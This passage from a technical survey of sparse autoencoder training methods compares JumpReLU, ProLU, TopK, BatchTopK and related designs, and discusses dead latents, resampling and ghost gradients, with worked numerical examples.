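Interference raises the threshold considerably. Take the feature described earlier that is present half the time, with scores around 2 (standard deviation 0.5) when present and around 0 (standard deviation 1) when absent. Suppose the score equals the feature's true strength when it is present, and nothing lies along the direction when it is absent. A genuine activation at the threshold θ then lowers the squared error by θ², and a false one raises it by θ². With λ = 0, the threshold settles where the two are equally likely, at about 1.17. With λ = 1, it settles at about 1.43. Without interference, the thresholds would be 0 and 1. Much of the threshold in this example therefore comes from the reconstruction error, because false positives worsen the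 reconstruction even without a penalty.

### Estimating the gradient from a batch

Training sees a finite batch, in which almost no score equals the threshold exactly. *Jumping Ahead* therefore uses the scores close to the threshold to stand in for those at it. During the backward pass, the training code replaces the missing derivatives with invented ones:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z)}{\partial\theta} := -\frac{\theta}{\varepsilon}K\!\left(\frac{z-\theta}{\varepsilon}\right), \qquad \frac{\partial H(z-\theta)}{\partial\theta} := -\frac{1}{\varepsilon}K\!\left(\frac{z-\theta}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

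K is 1 when the score lies within ε/2 of the threshold and 0 otherwise, and ε is called the bandwidth. Raising a threshold past a score lowers the latent's output by θ, and the formula spreads this drop evenly over a window of width ε. Invented gradients of this kind are known as straight-through estimators, and researchers often justify them only by the fact that they work. These ones have a derivation. Over a batch of N inputs they add up to

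$$\frac{1}{N\varepsilon}\sum_{\alpha=1}^{N}\big(I_i(x_\alpha)-\lambda\big)\,K\!\left(\frac{\pi_i(x_\alpha)-\theta_i}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

which is a standard statistical estimate, a kernel density estimate, of the true gradient of the average loss.

To illustrate the estimate, let θ = 1, λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.4, so the window runs from 0.8 to 1.2. Suppose four inputs in a batch of eight have scores inside it. The "true amount" is how much of the latent's direction the other latents leave unexplained.

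| Score | True amount | Latent | Error left along d | I | I − λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.10 | off | 0.10 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | off | 0.95 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 1.10 | 1.10 | on | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1.15 | 0.10 | on | −1.05 | −2.1 | −2.6 |

The last column sums to −2.0, and dividing by Nε = 3.2 gives a gradient of about −0.63. Because the gradient is negative, gradient descent raises the threshold. This is right because two of the four borderline scores are false positives or would be if the threshold were lower. The two genuine scores have an average I of 0.95, which is close to θ² and above λ, so on their own they would have lowered the threshold.

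A narrow window makes the estimate noisy. In the example, setting ε = 0.15 leaves only the score of 0.95 in the window, and the estimate becomes 1.4 / (8 × 0.15), or about 1.17. That single input would move the threshold the wrong way. A very wide window includes scores far from the threshold, such as the many interference scores near zero, so the estimate reflects inputs that a small change in the threshold would not affect.

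Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried a range of bandwidths and chose 0.001, with activations rescaled to a mean squared length of 1. They report that this value worked across models, layers and sites, although they suspected that statistics offers more principled ways to choose it. The shape of the kernel mattered little, as triangular, Gaussian and other common kernels gave similar curves on the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B.

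The same estimator works for other costs built from step functions. One version replaces the L0 term with

$$\lambda\left(\frac{\lVert f\rVert_0}{L_0^{target}} - 1\right)^2$$

so that the user sets the desired L0 instead of searching for the λ that produces it. On the layer 20 residual stream of Gemma 2 9B, this version gave a similar sparsity-fidelity curve and ended close to its targets. As written, the cost applies to each input separately, so it also discourages the number of active latents from varying between tokens.

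The L0 targets are harder to reach when something disturbs the scores. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports an experiment that adds random noise to the scores before the threshold. Under the heaviest noise, SAEs with a target L0 of 256 ended at 122 and 203, because the noise pushed scores below the thresholds faster than the sparsity penalty could lower the thresholds. At a milder noise level, L0 ended 30% above the target.

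### ProLU, a relative with a different estimator

Taggart (2024) proposed nearly the same activation function in *ProLU*, in the same week of April 2024 as the Gated SAE. Let m be the encoder's score before the bias b is added. ProLU outputs m if both m and m + b are positive, and zero otherwise. With b = −1, a score of 3 stays 3, where a ReLU would output 2, and a score of 0.8 becomes zero. For negative b, this is a JumpReLU with threshold −b. Konda and colleagues had used the same function with one threshold set by hand, whereas Taggart learned a threshold for each latent.

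The bias has no true gradient here either, so Taggart tried two substitutes. The simpler one copies the gradient of a ReLU, which is 1 whenever the latent is active. The other replaces the derivative of the step function with the derivative of a ReLU. For an active latent with score m, this gives a substitute gradient of m for the bias and 1 + m for the encoder score.

Every active input affects the ProLU bias, and inputs far above the threshold affect it most, whereas only inputs near the JumpReLU threshold update it. ProLU also keeps the L1 penalty, which still pushes active values toward zero.

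With ProLU, Taggart found a better trade-off between L0 and the language model's performance than with either an L1 penalty or one based on square roots, but was unsure why. Using the invented gradient for the bias alone worked significantly worse. ProLU's gain appeared only when sparsity was measured by L0. When Taggart plotted squared error against the L1 norm, the two quantities in the loss, ordinary ReLU SAEs were among the best at every sparsity level. Taggart tentatively suggested that the invented gradients happened to point more towards low L0 than the true gradients of the L1 loss do. Gao and colleagues later found that ProLU reconstructed less accurately than Gated and TopK SAEs at the same sparsity.

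### Anthropic's version of JumpReLU

In its *Circuits Updates* of January 2025, Anthropic described a different way to train the same JumpReLU function. Its loss, leaving out a small extra term that keeps latents alive, is

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda_S \sum_i \tanh\!\big(4\, f_i \lVert d_i\rVert\big)$$

The penalty uses the tanh function that the team had dropped in 2024, now applied to latents with thresholds. A latent that contributes 0.25 to the reconstruction adds 0.76λ_S to the loss, one that contributes 0.5 adds 0.96λ_S, and one that contributes 1 adds 0.999λ_S. Except for weak latents, the penalty is therefore close to λ_S times the number of active latents.

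Unlike the L0 count, the tanh penalty has a slope wherever a latent is active. Anthropic says the change lets gradients flow through the straight-through estimator to all parameters, where the original trained only the thresholds this way. In its published formulas, the derivative of JumpReLU with respect to the score is the usual 1 for active latents and 0 for inactive ones. The penalty's gradient reaches the encoder and the decoder lengths because the tanh penalty depends on the latents' values. Training can therefore make a latent sparser by changing its encoder row or bias as well as its threshold.

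The bandwidth is 2, which is 2,000 times the original number, but the two recipes scale their data differently, and relative to the average length of the activations the window is only about 31 times as wide. At Anthropic's usual scale, activations with 4,096 numbers have an average length of 64, so a window of 2 is about 3% of that length, compared with 0.1% in the original. Anthropic's batches are also eight times as large (32,768 inputs against 4,096). Each latent's window would therefore contain roughly 250 times as many scores per step, if scores were equally dense around the thresholds. The extra scores make the estimate less noisy, but the wider window makes it more biased.

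The sparsity weight also follows a different schedule. The original raises λ to its final value over the first 10,000 steps, about 40 million of its 8 billion tokens, while Anthropic raises λ_S linearly from zero over the whole run. Anthropic gives the final value as around 10 in one part of the update and suggests 20 as a default in another.

A toy experiment offers some support for starting with many active latents. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built artificial data with an average of 11 features present per input. They trained SAEs while directly controlling the average number of active latents, which they moved to 11 during training. SAEs that started at 20 learned the correct features, while those that started at 2 still had many incorrect ones at the end. The experiment used a different activation function, BatchTopK, so it is evidence only for the direction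 of the schedule.

| Design | Sparsity cost | Signal that trains the cut-off | What the sparsity cost trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated | L1 on gate scores | Reconstruction from the gate scores, plus the L1 cost | Gate bias and shared encoder directions |
| ProLU | L1 on latent values | Every active input | Encoder weights and biases |
| JumpReLU, July 2024 | L0 | Inputs with scores in a narrow window | Thresholds only |
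| JumpReLU, January 2025 | tanh of each latent's contribution | Inputs with scores in a wide window | Thresholds, encoder and decoder lengths |

### How hard is the original method to train?

Anthropic published no benchmark with its recipe and said it had not tested each choice extensively. The main argument for the recipe has been that it is easier to use. One practitioner reported in 2025 that the original method took about two billion tokens to train, and that for roughly the first billion, L0 hardly fell and raising the sparsity weight seemed to do nothing. With Anthropic's version, L0 responded to the sparsity weight much as it does in an SAE with an L1 penalty. The practitioner also got Anthropic's version to work on toy models, which they had never managed with the original. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used Anthropic's version for their JumpReLU experiments, in which L0 tended to stay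 near the true number of features over a wide range of sparsity weights.

The original settings may partly explain the slow start. Training adjusts the logarithm of each threshold, starting from 0.001, with a learning rate of 0.00007. Adam, the optimiser in both recipes, moves a parameter by about the learning rate per step when its gradient is steady. If 50 latents with equal values and perpendicular directions reconstruct an activation of length 1, each value is about 0.14, so a useful threshold might be around 0.05. Getting there from 0.001 would take about 56,000 steps, or 230 million tokens, even if every step moved the threshold in the same direction. Progress will be slower still because the window is so narrow that many batches will contain no score near a given threshold. This rough estimate accounts for only part of the reported billion tokens.

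The slow start does not contradict *Jumping Ahead*. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained all their SAEs on 8 billion tokens and reported that the SAEs had converged by then, but this does not show how long L0 took to fall. Researchers with enough compute still use the method. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the original estimator, its bandwidth of 0.001 and a target L0 for SAEs on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. It covered three sites in every layer of the two smaller models.

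The failure on toy data may be due more to the bandwidth than to the method. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial data, uses the original training procedure but sets the initial threshold and the bandwidth to 1.0, a thousand times the published values. It also automatically adjusts the sparsity weight to reach a chosen L0. With these settings, the JumpReLU SAEs performed well and had few dead latents.

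## What changes when the number of active latents is fixed in advance?

With a sparsity penalty, the user picks λ, trains the SAE and only then learns its L0. A TopK SAE reverses the order. The user picks a number k, and for every token the activation function keeps the k largest scores and sets all the others to zero. Makhzani and Frey had used this rule on images in 2013, and Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, applied it to language models in June 2024:

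$$f = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec})\big), \qquad L = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2$$

Their code also applies a ReLU, so no latent can be negative. This made no visible difference to training, because the k largest scores are almost always positive.

The loss needs no sparsity term because no setting of the weights can switch on more than k latents. Without that term, the loss no longer shrinks the active values. In the one-latent example, the loss is just (a − f)², which is lowest at f = a. With several active latents, the best values satisfy d_i · (x − x̂) = 0 for each of them, instead of the λ/2 that the L1 penalty gave. The remaining error is then perpendicular to every active direction, and if the decoder bias is zero, the reconstruction bias R is exactly 1. A real encoder misses these values because it computes each score in a single pass, but the loss does not favor values that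 are too low.

Gao and colleagues tested for shrinkage by recording which latents were active, freezing the decoder, and searching for the non-negative activation values that gave the lowest squared error. In ReLU SAEs, these values were higher on average than the originals. In TopK SAEs, they differed less from the originals and in no particular direction. The new values noticeably reduced the error for both designs, so TopK's original values are unbiased but not optimal. They closed only part of the gap between ReLU and TopK, which fits the evidence from Gated SAEs that an L1 penalty also harms the choice of latents or their directions.

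TopK adds a new reason to fix the length of the decoder directions. Doubling a latent's encoder row and halving its decoder direction would leave its contribution unchanged but move the latent up the ranking. If all decoder directions have length one, a latent's value equals the size of its contribution, so TopK ranks latents by how much they contribute.

### What a fixed budget costs

A TopK SAE uses exactly k latents for every token, regardless of how many are needed to reconstruct the token's activation vector. The beginning-of-sequence token is an extreme case. Its activation vector is always the same, so one latent could reproduce it, but an SAE with k = 32 still uses 32. Gao and colleagues list this as a limitation and say that ideally the constraint would apply to the average number of active latents.

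TopK also takes more computation than a threshold, which is applied to each score separately, because it requires a partial sort to find the k largest of perhaps 100,000 scores for every token. In their comparisons, Rajamanoharan and colleagues used an approximate algorithm that was much faster and gave similar results.

The most serious drawback is that latents outside the top k learn nothing from an input. The gradient for a decoder direction is −2f_i(x − x̂), which is zero when f_i is zero, and the encoder row gets no gradient either. A ReLU latent also learns nothing from inputs on which it is off, but whether it is on depends only on its own score. Under TopK, a latent with a score of 2 learns nothing if k others score higher. A latent that always ranks too low would never improve, so Gao and colleagues add AuxK, an extra loss for dead latents.

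The user also has to choose k, and reconstruction error is a poor guide. In Bal's toy model, raising k from 4 to 13 cut the TopK reconstruction loss from 0.011 to 0.0003, but the score for recovering the well-represented features fell from 1.00 to 0.11. If each feature is present on 5% of inputs, as the model's stated sparsity of 0.95 implies, fewer than two of the 32 features are present at a time on average, so even k = 4 is generous. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) proposes choosing k from the data. It trained an SAE with sparsemax, whose number of non-zero outputs varies with the input, and used the average number as k.

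### Changing k after training

Since k is only a setting of the activation function, it can be changed after an SAE is trained. When Gao and colleagues tried this, reconstruction kept improving for values slightly above the training k and then became substantially worse, although the effect on the language model's predictions was milder. They describe this as a sort of overfitting to k.

Adding latents beyond the top k can make the reconstruction worse, for the same reason that a barely active latent can in a JumpReLU SAE. Adding a latent with value f lowers the squared error only if the remaining error along its direction is more than f/2. If f is 0.5 and the remaining error is 0.1, the squared error rises by 0.15. Training never pushes the (k+1)th score towards a useful value, because that latent doesn't affect the loss on that token.

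Multi-TopK adds a second reconstruction term, for example L(k) + L(4k)/8, where L(k) is the squared error with k latents. This gives a gradient to the latents ranked between k and 4k. Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction then improved steadily as they raised k at test time, though it was slightly worse at the training k. With Multi-TopK, they could also safely replace the fixed count with a fixed threshold after training. With plain TopK, the threshold matched the fixed count's error only when L0 was below the training value, and did worse above it.

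Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability*, extended the idea to every budget up to a maximum K:

$$L = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\lVert x - \hat{x}_j\rVert^2$$

Here x̂_j is the copy built from the j largest latents. Adding the latents one at a time gives all K copies in a single pass, and using only every eighth term worked equally well. A training step took 10.05 milliseconds, compared with 9.92 for plain TopK with the same optimised code. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, one such SAE with K = 128 matched or beat separate TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained at 32, 64 and 128. The result covers a single layer of a single model, but it removes the main practical reason for training a family of TopK SAEs. (Matryoshka SAEs nest the loss differently, over growing parts of the dictionary.)

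### Sharing the budget across a batch

BatchTopK fixes the average number of active latents per token instead of requiring every token to use the same number. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, pool the scores of all B inputs in a training batch and keep the k × B largest. The loss is still the squared error plus AuxK.

Suppose a batch has two inputs and k = 2, so four values are kept. Suppose also that there are four latents with perpendicular directions, and that each latent's score equals the amount of that latent's direction in the input.

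| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Input B | 0.2 | 4.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The squared error is then the sum of the squares of the scores that each rule drops.

| Rule | Kept for A | Kept for B | Error on A | Error on B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 5.0, 3.0 | 4.0, 0.9 | 4.16 | 0.29 | 4.45 |
| BatchTopK | 5.0, 3.0, 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.16 | 1.10 | 1.26 |

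BatchTopK moves one active latent from B, where it reduced the squared error by 0.81, to A, where it reduces it by 4. The total error falls by more than two thirds, although B's reconstruction gets worse. With perpendicular directions and exact scores, keeping the largest values gives the lowest possible total error. In a real SAE the directions overlap, and the rule relies on the assumption that larger values matter more to the reconstruction.

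Bussmann and colleagues found that under BatchTopK, some tokens had a single active latent and others had more than 80. The tokens with the fewest were mostly beginning-of-text markers. In their tests on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK generally reconstructed activations better than TopK at the same average L0.

Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, independently arrived at the same rule, named Mutual Choice, by treating sparsity as a budget of matches between tokens and latents. TopK limits the matches per token, while Mutual Choice limits only the total. Feature Choice limits the matches per latent, so each latent fires on a set number of tokens in the batch, those where its score is highest. This leaves no latent permanently unused, but the numbers have to be realistic. Giving every latent the same number of tokens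 recovered over 10% less of the language model's performance than giving a few latents many tokens and most latents few, a pattern like that of word frequencies.

### From a batch rule to a threshold

The batch rule is awkward once training ends. Whether a latent is active on one token depends on which other tokens happen to be in the batch, so the same sentence could be analysed in two ways on two occasions. Bussmann and colleagues therefore record the smallest surviving value in each of many batches and average these into one threshold:

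$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{X}\big[\min\{f_{i}(x) : x \in X,\ f_{i}(x) > 0\}\big]$$

X is a batch, and the minimum is over all its inputs and latents. In the example, the smallest surviving value is 2.0. If the next batch gave 1.6, the threshold would be the average of the two, 1.8. A new input with scores of 2.5, 1.9, 1.7 and 0.3 would then have two active latents whatever else was in its batch, and an input with no score above 1.8 would have none. The average number of active latents is then only approximately k, and it can drift if the new text differs from the training text.

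Balagansky and colleagues found that replacing a per-token TopK rule with a constant threshold changed the share of variance explained only slightly on Gemma 2 2B, at an average L0 of 64. The share rose by 0.0013 for a BatchTopK SAE and fell from 0.8577 to 0.8511 for an SAE trained with TopK.

After training, a BatchTopK SAE is a JumpReLU SAE in which all latents have the same threshold. Training it requires no straight-through estimator, bandwidth or search for λ, but a shared threshold may not suit every latent. Suppose one latent's true activations are around 0.8 and interference never pushes its score above 0.2, while another's are around 3 and interference reaches 1.5. Respective thresholds of 0.5 and 2 would separate true activations from interference. A shared threshold of 0.5 lets in the second latent's false positives, and a shared threshold of 2 stops the first latent from firing.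 The encoder cannot easily compensate, because rescaling a latent's score would also rescale its contribution, and shifting its bias would cause the same conflict between detection and magnitude as in a ReLU SAE.

Using a single threshold for all latents loses something only because of interference. Without interference, every JumpReLU threshold would settle at √λ. Interference shifts the best cut-off by different amounts for different latents, and a single threshold can't match that variation. Ayonrinde points out that JumpReLU and Gated SAEs assume larger values matter more within a latent, but never have to compare latents with different natural scales. No design with a magnitude cut-off can keep an activation below the cut-off, even if it is crucial in its context.

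### Do long activation vectors take too many latents?

The pooled ranking also favours inputs with long activation vectors. In the two-input example, tripling the length of B's activation vector without changing its direction gives scores of 0.6, 12.0, 2.7 and 1.5. The four largest values in the batch are now 12.0, 5.0, 3.0 and 2.7, so B gets a second latent and A loses its third, even though the content of both inputs is the same as before.

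In the ICML 2026 workshop paper *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler argue that this is the wrong behaviour for most current language models. These models rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each attention block or MLP, so the original length has little effect on the later layers. Naihin and Stambler tested this at three layers of Qwen3-8B by swapping either the direction or the length of activations between random pairs of tokens. Swapping directions disturbed the model's predictions 87 to 2,560 times as much as swapping lengths did.

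They keep BatchTopK but change the score that it ranks. Let x_c be the input minus the decoder bias, and let w_i be the latent's encoder row, rescaled to length one:

$$s_i(x) = e^{b}\,\lVert x_c\rVert^{a}\,\cos(x_c, w_i) + b_{enc,i}$$

The exponent a is learned. With a = 1 the score equals the ordinary score up to a constant factor, and with a = 0 the length of the input has no effect. An input of length 10 with a cosine of 0.2 has an ordinary score of 2.0, and one of length 3 with a cosine of 0.6 has 1.8, so the worse match ranks higher. With a = 0.26, the value learned at layer 18, the scores become 0.36 and 0.80 (taking b and the encoder bias as zero).

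Dropping length altogether fails because cosines never exceed 1, which made the latent values far too small to rebuild vectors with lengths in the hundreds. A version with no learned scale explained 0.9% of the variance, and 97% of its latents were dead. A second working version gives each latent its own exponent, which is the sum of a shared base and an individual offset. Without the shared base, most latents died at a deep layer.

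The main comparison used layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, 65,536 latents, k = 80 and 500 million tokens. Probing accuracy here is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the best latent, averaged over eight labelled text tasks.

| | Ordinary score | One shared exponent | One exponent per latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.770 | 0.769 | 0.771 |
| Probing accuracy | 0.667 | 0.808 | 0.813 |
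| Latents a language model could explain | 20.1% | 21.3% | 19.2% |

The gain in probing is large, with no loss of reconstruction, but the individual latents are no easier to explain. Naihin and Stambler attribute the gain to the two SAEs learning different latents. They matched 8,661 latents between the ordinary SAE and the cosine SAE, and found that 86% of the activations of the ordinary SAE's unmatched latents fell on the longest quarter of tokens. When they restricted both SAEs to the matched latents, the probing gap fell from 14.9 points to 2.0.

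One of their own experiments complicates this account. They took an ordinary SAE trained on 50 million tokens and computed its scores with the cosine formula without changing its weights. Its probing accuracy rose from 0.694 to 0.763, almost matching the 0.766 of an SAE trained with the cosine score. Most of the gain at that budget therefore seems to come from how the scores are computed, and the ordinary dictionary must already contain usable directions. The change also reduced the variance explained from 0.709 to 0.599.

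The claim that the trained exponents rule out the ordinary score is also weaker than it looks. The exponents start at 0, and at layer 27 their mean was still rising, from about 0.01 after 5 million tokens to 0.11 after 50 million and 0.36 after 500 million, though no exponent passed 0.5. Naihin and Stambler also report that the ordinary SAE's reconstructions of the longest quarter of tokens were 9.5 times too long. This is hard to reconcile with 77% of variance explained overall, even though they point to the small variance within that quarter.

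Part of the problem may lie in the squared error, since BatchTopK's ranking follows the loss. Squared error counts a 10% mistake on a vector of length 100 as a hundred times worse than a 10% mistake on one of length 10, so spending more latents on long vectors is arguably the correct response to the objective. However, when Naihin and Stambler reweighted the loss to equalise the gradients from short and long tokens, they closed only 1.9% to 6.8% of the probing gap.

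The cosine score also raised probing accuracy under per-token TopK, from 0.731 to 0.802, so batch-wide pooling is not the whole cause either. Input length barely affects the ranking under per-token TopK, because it multiplies every latent's score equally. The comparison is hard to interpret, though, because 91.7% of the ordinary TopK SAE's latents were dead, against 6.1% with the cosine score. Gao and colleagues had used AuxK to keep the dead share to 7% in an SAE with 16 million latents, so the baseline here was probably poor.

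The advantage shrank to 3.4 points on Gemma 2 2B and disappeared at the deep layers of Pythia and Falcon models, which use an older form of rescaling. The ordinary score did better on sentiment classification. Naihin and Stambler could not test JumpReLU, because in runs of 50 million tokens its L0 stayed in the thousands across a thirtyfold range of penalties. This is consistent with the complaints that the original JumpReLU method becomes sparse slowly.

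### Weak activations below the cut

TopK sets every score after the kth to zero but puts no pressure on those scores to be small. A latent may have a moderate positive score on thousands of inputs that have little to do with its feature, and it becomes active on any of them where the other scores happen to be low. Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, add a sparsity penalty to TopK SAEs to deal with this surplus. They apply it to the scores before selection. Let a be the list of scores after a ReLU and f the list after TopK. They tried two penalties, each on its own:

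$$R_1 = \lVert \mu\odot(a - f)\rVert_1, \qquad R_2 = \frac{\lVert \mu\odot a\rVert_1}{\lVert \mu\odot a\rVert_2}$$

The first is an L1 penalty on only the rejected scores, so it doesn't shrink the k selected values. An ordinary L1 penalty on all the scores lowered reconstruction quality much faster as its strength grew.

The second penalty is the sum of the scores divided by the length of the score vector, ‖a‖₁/‖a‖₂. Doubling every score leaves this ratio unchanged, so the penalty does not favour smaller values overall. The square of the ratio is a rough count of the latents in use. For scores of 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the square is 25/10.5, or about 2.4, and for 4.5, 0.5, 0 and 0 it is about 1.2. Minimising the ratio lowers scores below ‖a‖₂²/‖a‖₁ and raises scores above it. In the first list that level is 2.1, so the 3 grows and the other three shrink. The penalty therefore distorts the selected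 values, making strong ones stronger and weak ones weaker.

The mask μ is 1 for latents that TopK selected at least once in the batch and 0 for the rest. An unselected latent gets no gradient from the reconstruction, so a penalty would only push it further down. In one setting with the first penalty, removing the mask raised the number of dead latents from 40 to 2,514 out of 8,192.

Jacquier and colleagues tested the penalties on image embeddings from three vision models (CLIP, SigLIP2 and a supervised vision transformer), with two datasets and k set to 32, 64 or 128, which gives 18 settings. Their main measure is a monosemanticity score, which is high when the images that activate a latent resemble each other. The table shows the settings with the smallest and largest gains from the first penalty and one in between, all on ImageNet.

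| Setting | Measure | TopK | With R₁ | With R₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP2, k = 32 | Monosemanticity | 0.586 | 0.594 | 0.586 |
| | Variance explained | 0.774 | 0.774 | 0.775 |
| CLIP, k = 64 | Monosemanticity | 0.464 | 0.505 | 0.483 |
| | Variance explained | 0.824 | 0.824 | 0.826 |
| Supervised transformer, k = 32 | Monosemanticity | 0.346 | 0.474 | 0.414 |
| | Variance explained | 0.776 | 0.780 | 0.800 |

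The gains are consistent but vary widely in size. They may be slightly overstated, because Jacquier and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty to maximise monosemanticity on validation data, and plain TopK has no equivalent setting to tune. A check against ImageNet's class labels also showed an improvement. For the supervised transformer at k = 32, the first penalty raised the average share of a latent's activating images that belonged to its most common class from 24% to 38%.

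Both penalties also reduced the overfitting to k. When Jacquier and colleagues kept more latents at test time than in training, the error of the plain TopK SAE rose, while the error with either penalty stayed almost flat. When they kept fewer, only the second penalty helped, as it concentrates more of the reconstruction in the strongest few latents. Multi-TopK addresses the same weakness by training the surplus latents to improve the reconstruction, whereas the first penalty makes them too small to raise the error much.

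None of these experiments used a language model. An image embedding is a single vector per image, so it lacks the sharp differences between tokens that cause problems for BatchTopK. The closest evidence from text is the GPT-2 experiment in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, which also added an L1 penalty to TopK SAEs.

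## Why do latents die, and what keeps them alive?

A latent that never fires adds nothing to any reconstruction, so an SAE with many dead latents has an effective dictionary much smaller than its total number of latents. Dead latents are also hard to revive because they get no gradient.

### How a latent gets stuck

The reconstruction error gives a latent's weights no gradient on tokens where the latent is off. This is normal on any single token, since nearly all latents are off. But if a latent is off on every token, its weights stop changing. It then stays off unless something else raises its score, such as a change in the decoder bias, or, in a TopK SAE, other latents' scores fall.

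An L1 penalty makes it easy for latents to die. Whenever a latent is on, the penalty pushes its value down with strength λ, and the reconstruction error pushes it up with strength 2d_i · (x − x̂). A latent that starts with a random direction explains little of the error, so the downward push is usually stronger. Each step like this makes the latent fire less often, and nothing pushes it back up while it is off. In February 2024, Anthropic described the penalty as killing latents before they find a useful direction and called this a constant struggle.

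The evidence came from very wide SAEs in *Towards Monosemanticity*, where most latents fired extremely rarely and had no obvious meaning. Neel Nanda's replication found that the encoder rows of these latents all pointed nearly the same way, while their decoder directions looked random. Anthropic traced the shared direction to a few of the language model's neurons that are weakly active on every input. Because these neurons barely vary, putting weight on them works like an extra negative bias. If training only pushes a latent down, its weights on the informative neurons shrink towards zero, and its weights on the constant neurons grow in whichever direction lowers its score.

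### How many die, and who counts as dead

More latents died in larger dictionaries. Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 small without measures to prevent dead latents, and found that up to 90% of latents were dead in a test with about 2 million latents and k = 32. They also cite an Anthropic SAE in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive. Both figures count a latent as dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens. Dead latents made reconstruction substantially worse and wasted much of the compute.

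The cut-off for calling a latent dead matters, because a useful latent for a rare feature can look dead. If a feature appears at random on one token in a million, its latent has a 14% chance of not firing for 2 million tokens, the cut-off that Anthropic used earlier in 2024, but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of not firing for 10 million.

*SynthSAEBench* counted dead latents over a million artificial samples and found more of them in BatchTopK SAEs at an L0 of 15, and especially in Matryoshka SAEs, despite an auxiliary loss meant to revive them. These latents fired occasionally, but far too rarely to count as alive. The paper attributes this to training settling into a poor local minimum. If so, reviving a latent briefly is not enough, because it also has to represent something that neighbouring latents don't already explain.

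### Resampling

Bricken and colleagues reinitialized dead latents during training. At intervals, they found the latents that had not fired for a long time and pointed each one's decoder direction and encoder row at an input that the SAE reconstructed badly. This gave the latent an immediate use, because it could reduce error that the other latents had left. They set the new encoder row to a small norm so that the latent would start with small activations and disturb the rest of the SAE less.

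Resampling abruptly changes a network in the middle of training, and the details affect how well it works. A practitioner's post, *my best guess at the important tricks for training 1l saes*, recommends cutting the learning rate to a tenth after each resampling and raising it back to normal over 1,000 steps. With this schedule, SAEs with about 131,000 latents preserved the language model's performance noticeably better. The post also suggests that fewer latents die at a low learning rate, although it bases this on runs that stopped early.

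Designs with learned thresholds can also become unstable when resampled latents keep their old thresholds. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes SAEs whose reconstruction collapsed during training at one site in SmolLM3-3B, an open language model. Every run that also reset the thresholds of its resampled latents stayed stable, while every run that kept the old thresholds was unstable for at least part of the time. The collapse occurred only at this site, which had the widest range of activation sizes in the study.

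### Ghost gradients

In January 2024 Anthropic proposed a way to revive latents continuously instead of in bursts. The SAE first reconstructs the input as usual, leaving an error e = x − x̂. The training code then runs only the dead latents, with an exponential in place of the ReLU, and compares their output with the error:

$$g = c\sum_{i\ \text{dead}} e^{\pi_i}\,d_i, \qquad L_{ghost} = \kappa\,\lVert e - g\rVert^2$$

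The factor c makes g half as long as the error, and κ makes the new term as large as the ordinary reconstruction loss. Training treats both as constants.

The exponential is positive and increasing everywhere, so even a latent with a score of −5 has a nonzero output and gradient. The latent can increase that output only by raising its score, which brings it closer to firing. Because g is kept shorter than the error, it usually needs to grow. However, raising all the dead latents' scores together reduces the loss only if g points within 60 degrees of the error. Until then, the gradient turns the decoder directions towards the error but lowers the scores overall.

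The method left very few dead latents, often none, and the SAEs performed at least as well as resampled ones with the same number of live latents. The method also roughly doubled the compute needed for training. Anthropic argued that this was often worthwhile, because more than half the latents in a very large SAE could die even with resampling.

Doubts about ghost gradients followed within weeks. In February, Anthropic reported that a bug had treated every latent as dead at the start of training, and that fixing it made the training loss worse. Ghost gradients had helped a lot on one-layer models but made little difference in initial experiments on larger ones, and the team did not feel it understood when or why they helped. By March, after other changes and bug fixes, Anthropic no longer saw meaningful gains from several of its earlier interventions and revised its view of ghost gradients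 accordingly.

Another problem is that κ always makes the ghost term as large as the main loss, so a single dead latent receives the whole signal that thousands of dead latents would otherwise share.

### Starting with matched encoder and decoder

Simpler changes replaced ghost gradients. In the training recipe that Anthropic published in April 2024, the encoder starts as the transpose of the decoder, so each latent initially reads the direction it writes.

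Initializing each latent's encoder row to equal its decoder direction helps keep the latent alive. Suppose the reconstruction is still zero, and a latent with a decoder direction of length one fires with value 2. If its encoder row was drawn separately, the input may have no component along its decoder direction. The latent then raises the squared error by 4, and training will push its activation down. If the encoder row equals the decoder direction, a value of 2 means that the input extends 2 units in that direction, so the latent lowers the squared error by 4 and is useful from the first step. Many latents firing together can still overshoot, so Anthropic starts with short decoder directions, of length about 0.1.

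The recipe also raises λ from zero to its final value over the first 5% of training, which gives latents time to find a direction before the penalty reaches full strength. Under 1% of latents were dead at the end, counting a latent as dead if it had not fired in 10 million samples, so Anthropic stopped using both resampling and ghost gradients. It had raised the dictionary size to a few million latents without trouble. But nearly two thirds of the latents in the 34-million-latent SAE were dead, so results at one size may not hold at a larger one.

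### AuxK

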